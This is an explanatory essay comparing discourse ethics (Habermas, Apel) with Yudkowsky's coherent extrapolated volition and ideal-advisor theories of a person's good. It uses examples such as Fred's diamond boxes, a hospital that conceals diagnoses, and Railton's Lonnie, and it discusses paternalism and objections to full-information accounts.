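# Discourse ethics and extrapolated volition: two ways to idealize what people would accept or want

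## What is the difference between idealizing a discussion and idealizing a person?

Discourse ethics is a moral theory that the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed from the 1970s on. It holds that a norm, meaning a general rule about how people should act, is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and equal discussion. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. CEV resembles older ideal-advisor accounts in moral philosophy, which define a person's good as whatever a fully informed and rational version of that person would want for the actual person.

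These theories all idealize by replacing actual people or conditions with improved ones to find out what is justified or what people want. Apel and Habermas improve the discussion, while Yudkowsky and the ideal-advisor theorists improve the person.

### Why not go by what people want now?

People often want something because they are mistaken about a fact. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty person who stops wanting the liquid in a glass on learning that it is poison. People can also lack desires that would do them some good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points out that someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though they would love it. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy without knowing that it is a non-conscious robot built by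 mischievous aliens. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way. So wanting something does not settle whether it is worth wanting, even by the person's own standards.

A group's agreement can rest on a shared false belief too. It can also arise because some members dare not object, or have learned to see nothing to object to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Habermas describes women whose society falsely teaches them that natural laws fix the relations between the sexes. They may accept customs of marriage and housework that consistently disadvantage them because they believe they cannot hope for anything better. Their acceptance is real, but it is a poor justification for the customs because the people who benefit from them may have helped teach the false belief.

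### Fred and the diamond

In Yudkowsky's example, a man named Fred faces two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it is there, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision, and uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred still wants box B.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing Fred box A would not help him. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it, and will predictably wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond, and "box A" was only his guess at which one that was. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. These reasons all favor giving him box B, which is a good part of why the example is persuasive. In other cases they can conflict. A person might be happier in a life he would have refused had he seen it in advance,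 and then a helper guided by his happiness would act differently from one guided by his informed choice.

Suppose first that Fred's neighbours deal with his mistake by talking to him. Habermas reserves the word *discourse* for discussion in which people try to reach agreement on a disputed claim by testing it with reasons alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the main things participants must presuppose: nobody with a relevant contribution is excluded, everyone has an equal chance to speak, speakers mean what they say, and only the strength of reasons moves people to agree or disagree. Habermas at first called a discussion that meets such conditions the ideal speech situation. A neighbour who has looked into box B can tell Fred about it, Fred can question her, and if her answers convince him, he will ask for box B himself.

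A helper who extrapolates Fred's volition instead predicts what Fred would want after specified improvements in his knowledge, reasoning or character. The helper imagines that Fred knows the fact about the diamond and works out that he would then pick box B. The real Fred need not learn or say anything. This step is so short, Yudkowsky remarks, that people skip over it and just say that Fred wants box B. But he then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what an extrapolated Fred would say the code of a safe and benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of schooling before he could answer. He might give quite different answers depending on how those years went, and today's Fred might not recognize the men he could become.

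Both methods lead to box B, but Fred changes his mind only in the discussion. In the extrapolation, somebody else works out what he would think if he changed it.

The line between improving conditions and improving people is less sharp than this suggests. Habermas's principle of universalization, (U), requires that everyone affected could freely accept the foreseeable effects of a norm on each person's interests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fully satisfying it would take participants with unlimited time, complete knowledge and no illusions about their own interests. Nobody is like that, which is one reason the principle covers only *foreseeable* effects. A fully ideal discussion would thus need ideal people. Yudkowsky, in turn, includes the words "grown up farther together" so that the extrapolation covers people's influence on one another. He does not want to model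 the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell.

### Where the two approaches part

Fred's acceptance is actual if he looks into both boxes and then asks for box B, but merely predicted if a helper forecasts that he would ask for it. CEV relies only on predicted acceptance. Habermas largely means discourse ethics as a theory of actual acceptance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, (U) reconstructs a practice in which real people establish through real discussions which norms are valid. Yet his discourse principle, (D), admits norms that "meet (or could meet)" with the approval of all affected. The word "could" allows for predicted acceptance, which is probably unavoidable because a norm against lying affects more people than could ever meet, including some not yet born.

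Both theories therefore face a doubt that Murphy (1999) traces through two debates. John Rawls derived principles of justice from the choices of imaginary contractors, and critics asked why those choices should bind real people. Other critics have asked why the desires of a person's hypothetical, fully informed self should have any authority over the actual person. Anyone who relies on a prediction of what people would consent to has to explain why it should count when they haven't actually consented.

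Habermas also distinguishes monological tests, which a single reasoner can carry out alone, from dialogical tests, which need several people reasoning together. His example of a monological test is the first formulation of Kant's categorical imperative, in which I ask whether I could will my maxim, the principle I act on, as a universal law. On Habermas's view, I must instead submit the maxim to everyone else and see whether they agree. CEV is monological in this sense, even though the AI would model people talking to one another, because one machine could do all the modelling without anyone else saying anything.

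Critics reply that Habermas's distinction makes no difference, because he allows advocatory discourse, in which participants argue on behalf of people who are absent or cannot speak. In the extreme case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, two people might speak for all of humanity, and it is not obvious what they add to one careful person doing the same. The objection is strong when far more people are absent than present, but much weaker for a rule in a village or a firm, where the people affected could all take part.

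The theories also differ in what they are trying to establish. Suppose a second person, Ana, wants the diamond too and at first guesses that it is in box B. She asks for B and Fred asks for A, so they have no quarrel. Once they are both informed, they both want B. Better information has shown each of them what is good for them, but it has also revealed a conflict that their ignorance was hiding. Who should get the diamond is a question about norms, such as whether the first to ask should have it or whether they should sell it and split the money. Habermas separates such questions from questions about what is good for a person or a community. What is good can vary with a person's history and values, whereas a moral norm binds everyone alike. An ideal advisor considers Fred's good and Ana's good separately. CEV covers all of humanity, so it needs some way of combining the results.

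An idealized result may be *evidence* for a right answer that holds independently of it, or it may *constitute* the right answer, in which case it cannot be mistaken. Sobel quotes the philosopher David Enoch's example of a watch, whose battery is worth keeping charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch's reading. If the reading itself made it noon, a flat battery would be no reason for repairs. Enoch sees a problem here for anyone who holds that idealized desires constitute a person's good, because there would be no reason to improve the desires unless there were already a good for them to track. Sobel replies that a careful ice cream taster cleanses her palate between flavours to learn what each one is really like, though she has no independent fact in view about which she ought to prefer. Once she knows what they are like, her liking settles the matter. This seems a fair reply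 for ice cream, though Sobel himself allows that the analogy is more contentious when the subject is no longer mere taste.

Habermas's position has a similar ambiguity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consensus under (D) as a good test of validity that does not constitute it, but also quotes his later claim that "ideally warranted assertability is what we mean by moral validity." Perhaps the easiest way to reconcile the two is that an ideal discussion would constitute validity, while any actual discussion is only evidence of how the ideal one would end. Interpreters still argue about this. Yudkowsky's view is much the same. He is willing to call the reply he would give after the improvements "the right answer," but he warns that a program does not extrapolate anyone's volition merely because its designers say it does. They could say the same of a program that models Fred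 as replaced with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. A real program can be wrong about what Fred would want, just as a real committee can be wrong about how the ideal discussion would end.

### What each theory was for

Apel and Habermas built discourse ethics to justify norms. Yudkowsky designed CEV as the first task for a powerful AI. He calls it the initial dynamic, a starting procedure for extrapolating wishes that the programmers choose and that may later replace itself. He writes that its purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want." The answer might be another AI, a constitution or a legislative procedure, so it could in principle be a parliament run on Habermas's rules. Because the two theories address partly different questions, it would be unfair to fault discourse ethics for not supplying code or CEV for not proving that promises bind.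 They compete where someone claims authority over other people on the ground that those people would accept, or would want, the result.

The two idealizations also developed separately, and informed desire came first. John Stuart Mill judged pleasures by the preferences of people acquainted with both, and later in the nineteenth century Henry Sidgwick tied a person's good to what he would desire if he could perfectly foresee what getting it would be like. Habermas was writing about the ideal speech situation by 1971. In 1973 Apel published a paper that tried to derive a minimal ethics from the preconditions of communication, and in 1983 Habermas set out his own programme, including (D) and (U).

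Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) is one of the main modern statements of the full-information view. Peter Railton published his own version in 1986. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes Railton's version, in which a person A becomes an all-knowing A+, who considers what he would want A to seek in A's actual circumstances. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2004 essay that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

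### When help goes against the person helped

Paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's own choice for that person's good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, acts without that person's consent, and acts only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good.

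Yudkowsky lists several ways to help Fred. Telling him to ask for box B is not paternalism, and neither is opening the boxes so he can look. Destroying box A with a flamethrower plainly is. Quietly moving the diamond into box A is harder to classify. Fred gets both the box he asked for and the diamond, and never learns that anyone intervened. He has not consented, but it is debatable whether he has lost any liberty. The definition includes the word "bypassing" to cover cases like this one, and a machine that acts on predicted wishes could produce many of them.

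The prediction is not consent that Fred has given. Some philosophers justify interference on the ground that all of us would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motivation, but that is an argument that the paternalism is justified without his actual consent.

It also matters whether the helper means to correct a person's means or his ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a paternalist *weak* if he interferes only with means that will defeat a person's own ends, and *strong* if he is also ready to overrule the ends. A weak paternalist may restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Fred's error about the box is about means. Yudkowsky's extrapolation also allows for the person Fred wishes he were, so it may correct his ends as well.

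When more than a diamond is at stake, the choice between improving the discussion and improving the person depends on three questions. The first is whether Fred must take part himself or a good enough model of him can take his place. The second is who does the idealizing, and so decides which facts to add, which pressures to remove and when to stop. The third is who may overrule whom if Fred listens to every argument and still asks for box A.

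## How does discourse ethics decide whether a norm is valid?

Most of the time people follow norms without discussing them. Suppose doctors in some country have long hidden a fatal diagnosis from a patient whenever her family asks. Nurses and relatives know the custom and follow it. Then one patient learns that the people around her have known for months that she is dying, and she tells her doctor he had no right to keep it from her.

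In Habermas's account of communication, a speaker makes several claims at once, and a hearer can reject any of them. *Public Discourse Between Counterfactual Idealisations and Practical Realisation in Public Sphere* (Škerlep, 2014) lists them as claims to truth, moral rightness and sincerity. When the patient says that the norm the doctor followed is wrong, she disputes a claim to rightness. She would have disputed a claim to truth if she had said that he had misread her scan, and a claim to sincerity if she had said that he did not mean it when he told her she looked well.

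The doctor could brush her off, or offer her a better room if she drops the matter. If he wants to convince her, he has to give reasons, and they then move from action to discourse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people make this move when the shared understandings that normally coordinate their dealings break down, in order to renew the old consensus or replace it. Discourse about a norm is called *practical* discourse. Habermas described discourse as "unburdened of action" because the participants set aside the pressure to get something done and ask only whether the claim is justified.

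### The rules of the argument

Habermas sorts the rules of such an argument into three levels. The most basic are rules of logic and meaning, such as not contradicting oneself. Above these come rules of good faith: a speaker asserts only what she believes, and on request either justifies it or explains why she will not. The remaining rules protect the discussion from coercion and inequality, and here Habermas borrows from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

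1. Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
2. Anyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may use coercion, internal or external, to stop a speaker from exercising these rights.

The list is a sample, and Habermas never gives a complete one. None of the rules is about illness or honesty, because they are meant to govern disputes about any norm. But the right to express needs matters a good deal in the hospital. When the patient says that she would have used those months to make peace with her brother, she is contributing to the argument, and the doctors cannot dismiss what she says as mere emotion. The ban on internal coercion presumably covers the patient who stays silent because she has learned not to contradict doctors.

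### What the participants have to establish

These rules tell people how to argue, but not what an argument for a norm would have to show. That is the job of (D) and (U), which in their 1983 forms amount to this:

- (D): A norm can claim validity only if it meets, or could meet, with the approval of everyone it affects, as participants in a practical discourse.
- (U): A norm is valid only if everyone it affects can accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance is likely to have for the satisfaction of everyone's interests, and prefers them to those of the known alternatives.

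(D) makes a norm's validity depend on approval, and (U) describes what people should consider when they give or refuse that approval. Habermas introduced (U) as a bridging principle and compared it with the principle of induction. Scientists use induction to get from particular observations to a general law, and participants similarly use (U) to get from what they know about one another's interests to a conclusion about a norm.

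In the hospital case, the phrase "general observance" matters most. Concealing one diagnosis may spare a patient some misery, but if every doctor conceals diagnoses on request, no patient can rely on good news, including those who are well. Under the 1983 wording, the alternatives also matter. A hospital could ask all patients on admission how much they want to know, which would protect those who prefer not to hear without deceiving the rest. So it seems unlikely that everyone would accept the old custom. But that is only a prediction, and Habermas thinks the people concerned have to test the norm in a real discussion.

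He revised both principles in the 1990s. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), (D) became:

- (D): A norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse.

The wording has hardly moved, but the principle now has a different job. In 1983 Habermas called (D) the principle of discourse ethics. From 1992 it covers norms of action in general, legal ones included, and is neutral between morality and law. (U) became the specifically moral principle, and by 1996 it read in substance:

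- (U): A norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept what would foreseeably follow, side effects included, for each person's interests and value-orientations if people generally observed it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the changes as weakening (D) and strengthening (U). The older (U) gave a condition that every valid norm has to fulfil. The new version uses "if and only if", so any norm that fulfils the condition is valid. It also drops the comparison with known alternatives and adds "value-orientations". Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, explains that he added people's values to keep the discussion from marginalizing how particular individuals or groups understand themselves. A patient whose tradition holds that the family should deliver bad news can therefore give that as a reason, and the others have to consider it even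 if they find it strange.

The word "jointly" reflects Habermas's distinction between an agreement, which people reach because the same reasons convince them all, and a contract, which each party signs for private advantage. Apel gives an example of such a contract in an essay reprinted in Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990). Rival mafia groups may settle their differences for the sake of a shared higher goal, keeping the drug trade undisturbed. Their negotiations can be efficient and the terms acceptable to every group. But the people harmed by the deal have no part in the negotiations, and each group will break the deal as soon as it can cheat safely. A norm that passes (U) must be acceptable to those outsiders too.

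Habermas also argues that agreement on a norm helps to make the norm worthy of recognition, because the social world consists partly of the relations that people recognize as legitimate. Agreement on a fact, such as engineers' agreement that a bridge will hold, may be good evidence for the fact but does not help to make it true. He therefore describes moral insight as part discovery and part construction. The participants can still be wrong about a norm. Even when they are right, they may fail to act on it, since Habermas concedes that moral reasons motivate people only weakly. The doctor may realize that he should have told his patient the truth and still be too afraid to tell the next one.

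### Why should anyone accept the rules?

A sceptic might object that Alexy's rules are only the conventions of liberal professors. Habermas and Apel reply with a test based on performative contradiction, which occurs when what a person says conflicts with what she must take for granted in saying it. The philosopher G. E. Moore's example was "It is raining but I don't believe it." Both halves could be true together, since it may rain without my believing it. But by asserting that it is raining, I present myself as believing it, and the second half denies that I do.

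Apel applies the test to the rules of argument. Someone might assert as true that he has no obligation, even in principle, to recognize all possible partners in argument as having equal rights. On Apel's view, asserting something as true means claiming that it would stand up to anybody's objections, so the speaker relies on the equality he denies. This contradiction is less obvious than the one in Moore's sentence, and a reader has to accept much of Apel's theory of truth to find it equally obvious.

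Apel wanted the test to yield an ultimate justification of ethics. Critics usually object that any proof of a first principle must go on forever, assume its conclusion, or stop at a dogma. Apel accepts this for proofs that derive one statement from another, but denies that all justification takes that form. A person can also reflect on what she is doing while she argues. If she finds that she cannot dispute a principle without relying on it, the circularity that would invalidate a proof shows that the principle is unavoidable. For Apel, this principle is that of an ideal communication community, an unlimited community whose members have equal rights and settle their differences only by argument.

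He also considers the objection that such a principle binds people only while they argue. Two companies in a dispute over a river may fully respect each other as debaters and then go back to poisoning the water. He answers that anyone who seriously asks whether an ethical norm is binding has already asked for a solution by argument, and that no other way of justifying a disputed claim is conceivable. This reply has some force against a philosopher who demands a proof, but much less against a company that never asks whether the norm is binding.

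Habermas claims less than Apel. He thinks the test identifies the rules of argument but does not justify them, and that no moral norms follow directly from them. The duty to let everyone speak binds people while they argue, as the rules of chess bind players during a game, but it does not directly bind them elsewhere. Moral obligations arise only from particular norms that people have brought into discourse and found justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christoph Lumer found that Habermas still attempted Apel's kind of justification in the original manuscript of *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, but then dropped it.

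### The failed derivation of (U)

Even so, in 1983 Habermas hoped to derive (U) logically from the rules of discourse and what he called "a weak idea of normative justification", a minimal notion of what it means to justify a norm.

He still sketched the reasoning for (U) in 1998. If nobody with a relevant contribution may be left out and everyone may speak on equal terms, then only reasons that give equal weight to everybody's interests and values can influence the outcome. If there is also no deception or coercion, only reasons can decide the outcome. And if the participants assume that they are all aiming at agreement, they can accept the norm only together. Combined with the idea of justifying a norm, these conditions are supposed to imply (U).

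The first step of the derivation is already a problem, because an equal right to speak does not guarantee that one's interests count equally. Suppose the doctors hear the dying patient out and answer every question, but sincerely believe that a dying person's wish to know matters less than her family's peace of mind. They have broken none of Alexy's rules. Habermas can reply that she will remain unconvinced, so there will be no agreement. But her refusal counts against the norm only if a justified norm needs her agreement, and that requirement is a large part of the moral idea the derivation was meant to establish. If Habermas includes it in the premise about justification, the premise is no longer weak.

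His answer to the charge of circularity makes this gap easier to see. He says that the presuppositions of argument are not normative in the moral sense, and that open access to a discussion does not imply that any norm of action binds everyone. This frees the premises of hidden moral assumptions, but leaves it unclear how a moral principle could be derived from them.

Almost nobody thinks Habermas's derivation works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only possible exception among his followers and critics is William Rehg, a follower. Logi Gunnarsson argues that all of Habermas's arguments of this type fail, and describes them as drawing thick normative conclusions from slender premises. Habermas kept adding stronger premises over the years, which the encyclopedia describes as a tacit admission that the weaker ones were not enough.

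The philosopher Seyla Benhabib proposed in 1986 to give up Habermas's derivation. She thought (U) was redundant and wanted to base (D) on two openly moral premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. Roughly, everyone capable of speech deserves a hearing, and everyone in the conversation has the same standing. A drawback is that someone who rejects equal respect can reject the whole theory without contradicting himself. But her version makes its moral assumptions explicit, so readers can dispute them, and Habermas's derivation seems to need something like them anyway.

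By 1996 Habermas was instead presenting (U) as the result of an abduction, an inference to the best explanation. He motivates it with a story about a society that has become pluralistic. Its members no longer share a religion or an ethos, yet they still argue about right and wrong as if reasons could settle the matter. They do not want to fight or merely compromise. They first try to agree on a common picture of the good life and fail. All they still have in common is the practice of deliberating, so they look to its form for a standard of impartiality. (D) expresses that standard, and (U) is a proposal for applying it to moral norms.

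An explanation of this kind requires less than a proof, but it may make good sense of how people in such a society argue without giving people who argue differently a reason to adopt (U). Gordon Finlayson defends (U) as an inference to the best explanation, and Konrad Ott tries to justify it in a different way, but both agree that it rests on further premises from Habermas's theory of modernization. Some critics charge that theory with Eurocentrism. Habermas never quite gave up on proving (U). *Communicative Ethics* calls (U) "a proposal arrived at abductively" and a few paragraphs later describes its justification as a derivation from the presuppositions of argument together with (D).

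If the derivation fails, (U) may still be a good principle, but it no longer follows that a sceptic must accept it merely because he argues. Matthias Kettner concludes that the original project of deriving the moral point of view from the conditions for successful communication has disappeared. On a more modest reading, discourse ethics describes the commitments of people who already want to settle moral disputes impartially.

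### What is ideal about the discussion?

Discourse ethics idealizes the conditions under which people talk, which in Škerlep's list include as much time as the issues need. The patient and her doctors need only be able to speak and act to take part, and the rules don't make them cleverer or kinder than they are. None of the idealized conditions ever holds completely. Real discussions meet them to different degrees, and the participants have to suppose that theirs comes close enough if they want to treat the result as well grounded.

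The participants thus make the supposition themselves. Apel calls it a counterfactual anticipation because people who argue seriously treat the ideal communication community as if it already existed, though they know it does not. If the patient learned that the hospital had threatened to dismiss any nurse who took her side, she would stop regarding the nurses' agreement with the doctors as a reason to change her mind. She could object to the threat without a plan for a perfect hospital.

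The theory asks a lot of its participants, even apart from the complete knowledge that (U) would ideally require. They must try to take up one another's perspectives, an idea Habermas took from the American philosopher G. H. Mead, and be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others. Thomas McCarthy, in his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), stresses that their needs and interests are open to discussion and may change during it. But the participants do all this themselves in the conversation, with the minds they have, and nobody specifies in advance what a better-informed patient would be like and then consults her instead.

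Habermas later relied less on the phrase "ideal speech situation". In the 1983 essay he lists preconditions of argumentation, and in 1998 he writes of "pragmatic presuppositions". According to WordDisk's article on the ideal speech situation, critics in the 1970s objected that nobody could prove any particular conception of it completely correct. The phrase probably also hurt him by making the ideal sound like something people might try to build. Apel answers critics who read the related phrase "domination-free communication" this way and feared a Robespierre-like "terror of the ideal".

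Apel replies that a discussion free of domination still needs someone to chair it and a state to protect it. Actual talks also need time limits, an agreed agenda and representatives for those who cannot come. He thinks that trying to replace all institutions with permanent discussion would end in the rule of a charismatic leader. A politician in disarmament talks also must not assume that the other side is arguing in good faith, because the people she represents would suffer for her mistake. Apel regards the ideal as a standard that people can approach but never fully put into practice. The word "presupposition" conveys this better than "situation".

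### Moral norms and the good life

Now that the patient knows she is dying, she also has to decide how she wants to spend the time she has left. Resolving the dispute about the norm would not answer that question. Her doctor and neighbours need not agree with her answer, and a different one might be right for someone else with the same illness.

Habermas came to distinguish three uses of practical reason. Pragmatic reasoning finds means to ends that a person already has, such as the quickest way to reach her brother. Ethical reasoning concerns who she is and wants to be, or what a community with shared values takes to be a good life. Moral reasoning asks what is equally in everyone's interest, and (U) applies only to moral reasoning. These terms can be confusing because "ethical" and "moral" mean much the same in ordinary English. The distinction also makes "discourse ethics" a misnomer,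 and Habermas later said he should have called it the discourse theory of morality.

Habermas separates moral from ethical discourse because of modern pluralism. As McCarthy puts it, it is no longer plausible that philosophers could answer questions about the good life once and for all. A general theory can still describe how people with different ways of life might judge competing claims fairly. Habermas also holds that ethical discourse takes place within the limits of what is morally permissible, and that no ethical value can outweigh a moral norm. If concealment fails the test of (U), a family may not insist on it by appealing to its own idea of a good death.

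Charles Taylor and Martin Seel reject this ranking and hold that the good comes before the right. Others, including Benhabib, McCarthy and Hilary Putnam, doubt that Habermas can separate the two at all. His own revision of (U) gives them some support, because it requires a norm to respect each person's value-orientations, and participants cannot judge whether it does without discussing what people value. Habermas conceded that there is a "remnant of the good at the core of the right" but thought the two could still be distinguished. That seems defensible if the distinction is between kinds of question. Whether this woman should want to know is an ethical question, and whether doctors may decide that for her is a moral one, though the same facts about her values bear on both.

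Benhabib also objects that a morality confined to justice turns care and responsibility for particular people into a private matter, and that women's moral experience suffers most from this. Finlayson replies that participants in discourse have to put themselves in the place of concrete others, because imagining people in general would teach them nothing. A related worry is that a justified norm is too general to settle every particular case. For example, a norm of telling patients the truth might not settle what to say to a patient who has clearly and repeatedly asked not to hear it. Habermas accepts that justifying a norm leaves open how to apply it. He adopts Klaus Günther's principle of appropriateness, under which participants in a further discourse consider all the relevant features of the case to determine which valid norm fits it.

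Discourse ethics leaves the question of what would be good for a person to that person and the people she shares her life with. Ideal-advisor theorists, by contrast, think a general account of a person's good is possible.

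## How do ideal-advisor accounts define a person's good, and where do they fail?

Ideal-advisor theorists define a person's good by what a better-informed version of that person would want, not by a list of good things such as health, friendship or knowledge. The test is the same for everyone, but its result depends on the person, so a year alone at sea might be good for one woman but not for her sister.

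Henry Sidgwick supplied most elements of the ideal-advisor account. He measured how desirable a thing is by how strongly a person would desire it if she had, in words that Sobel quotes, "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual," and thought she could get it by her own action. This definition ranks goods as well as identifying them. The emotional part of the forecast matters a good deal, because a man who thinks of becoming a lighthouse keeper may know the hours, the pay and the number of storms a year, and still have no idea how the third winter would feel.

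Richard Brandt turned the forecast into a procedure that a person could at least begin. She calls the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and sees which of her desires survive. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, although it needs no therapist and nobody tells her what to value. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who is offered a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Only something in the professor's present outlook keeps him from preferring it already. Suppose it is a horror of California that he picked up from his parents as a boy. If the horror fades once he has pictured his working days there often enough, he should not count it against the move, but if it survives, he should count it, however odd it seems to his colleagues.

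### Railton's second step

A simple version of the test fails even in small matters. In a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author imagine someone who wants to go to the cinema. It would be good for her to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and has no wish to look them up. If her good were whatever she would want for herself when fully informed, it would not include looking up the times. It also would not include asking for directions or seeing a doctor about a strange pain, since people need to do these things only because they are not fully informed.

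Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, therefore uses two steps:

1. Give the actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Call the result A+.
2. Ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.

A+ may have no use for a cinema listing himself, but he can still want A to consult one.

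Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated as well as homesick, that milk would upset his stomach further, and that plenty of clear liquid would soon help. He knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquid but, all things considered, would still want Lonnie to want it. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but already wants clear liquids, and he perks up while Lonnie remains listless. Railton explains the difference by how well each man's wants match his interests. Their beliefs about their interests would not explain it, because Lonnie could be quite sure that milk would help and still feel no better.

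Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of the facts that Lonnie-Plus would go by, such as the dehydration, Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, and not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to want them. He compares the case to a sample of uranium that has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. Someone who knew all the relevant physics would put the chance at one in five, but his judgement would not make it so. Railton is closer than one might expect to treating the advisor as evidence of what is good for Lonnie. Still, until someone has a general theory of how people's desires vary with their beliefs, only the advisor can tell us which of the countless facts about Lonnie matter.

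Railton also accepts that the results may be unattractive. Some people's makeup might require "not-very-appetizing things" for them to flourish. He would call a cruel desire morally bad without insisting that satisfying it could never be good for the person who has it.

### Could one advisor know every life?

It is easy to imagine an advisor who understands Lonnie's stomach, but much harder to imagine one who can compare whole lives. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), calls the full-information approach unworkable. His main argument runs roughly like this:

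1. The advisor can rank the lives open to a person only if she knows vividly what each would be like.
2. She can know some of those lives in this way only by living them.
3. Living one life may leave her unable to experience another as someone who had lived only that other life would.
4. So no single advisor can know all the lives vividly enough to rank them.

Sobel later illustrated the third premise with first kisses. A person's first kiss could happen in many different ways, but an advisor who tried them one after another would soon no longer know what it was like never to have kissed anyone.

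One repair is to give the advisor amnesia. She lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. Sobel doubts this would work, as crazy88 and a co-author explain. Suddenly remembering a life as someone who has lived thousands of others may be very unlike living it, so she may still misjudge it. The process might also drive her mad. A theorist could stipulate that she stays sane, but anyone who could stay sane through it might be too unlike the original person to speak for her.

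Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a similar difficulty about character. She criticizes the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" that would take in every point of view a person might have in her different possible lives. In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) contrasts two kinds of choice. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach does not make someone a different person. But choosing whether to live attentively and kindly towards others or to stay stubbornly blind to their feelings determines which of her sensibilities she develops and which she stifles. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that this advisor is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. That seems right, but anyone who defines a person's good by an advisor's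 verdict still needs to give some reason to believe that the advisor would reach one.

Railton had sketched a reason in a footnote. People often have a fairly definite idea of how one new belief would change someone's desires. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving for it. A large change in belief can be made through many small ones, so answers about each small change might add up to an answer about A+. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which Railton admits is a big "if", and in Sobel's first-kiss example the order does affect it.

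Even if an ideal advisor could exist, they might judge a person's good badly. Murphy quotes Sobel's further claim that the limitations the account idealizes away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Suppose a woman treasures her one trip to the mountains, partly because she saved for years and does not expect another. An advisor who vividly knows every trip she could have taken may find this one ordinary. If Sobel is right, giving the advisor a better memory or more time would not help, since the trip means so much to the woman partly because she lacks both.

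One reply is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts in which the advisor knows everything about the options, not to those in which she knows as much as the person herself could. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, takes this approach. He distinguishes the preferences people actually have, the informed preferences they can form from accurate information and careful judgement, and the preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited mental capacity. He defends the theory based on informed preferences and calls the theory based on the last kind untenable. How much a person needs to know can then depend on the choice, so picking a savings account doesn't require knowing what many different lives would be like.

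Fumagalli draws on the economist Douglas Bernheim to show how this might work. For Bernheim, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice changes with the wording of a form, an economist should leave open which option is better for her, unless one of her choices rests on a demonstrable mistake about what the options were. If she will pay different amounts for the same thing depending on how a seller presents it, the economist may still be able to set upper and lower limits on its value to her.

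This avoids Sobel's impossibility argument, since real people can have informed preferences of this kind. But unlike a fully informed advisor's wishes, such a preference may change when the person learns one more fact, and then someone has to decide whether she knew enough before. Bernheim also concedes that his method may not settle much where people's choices are inconsistent in every domain.

### Why should the advisor's wishes count?

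Rosati has a second argument, which applies even if a fully informed advisor is possible:

1. Something is good for a person only if it connects with what she can care about.
2. To understand all of the person's options, the advisor may need emotional capacities that the person lacks.
3. The person may therefore be unmoved by what the advisor wants for her, even when she knows that the advisor wants it.
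4. So the advisor's wanting something for her does not make it good for her.

Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. To understand how uncomfortable she makes them, her advisor has to empathize with them. But the woman has little empathy, so the advisor's wish that she be gentler may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself would want her to. Railton's second step does not remove the difficulty, because A+ still advises A with the sensibilities of A+. Loeb, quoted by Fumagalli, similarly objects that the informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see how even his wishes *for* that person could bear on the person's good.

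Rosati is not certain how much this proves. She grants that the advisor's reactions can have authority as long as they address the concerns that made the person want a better-informed view.

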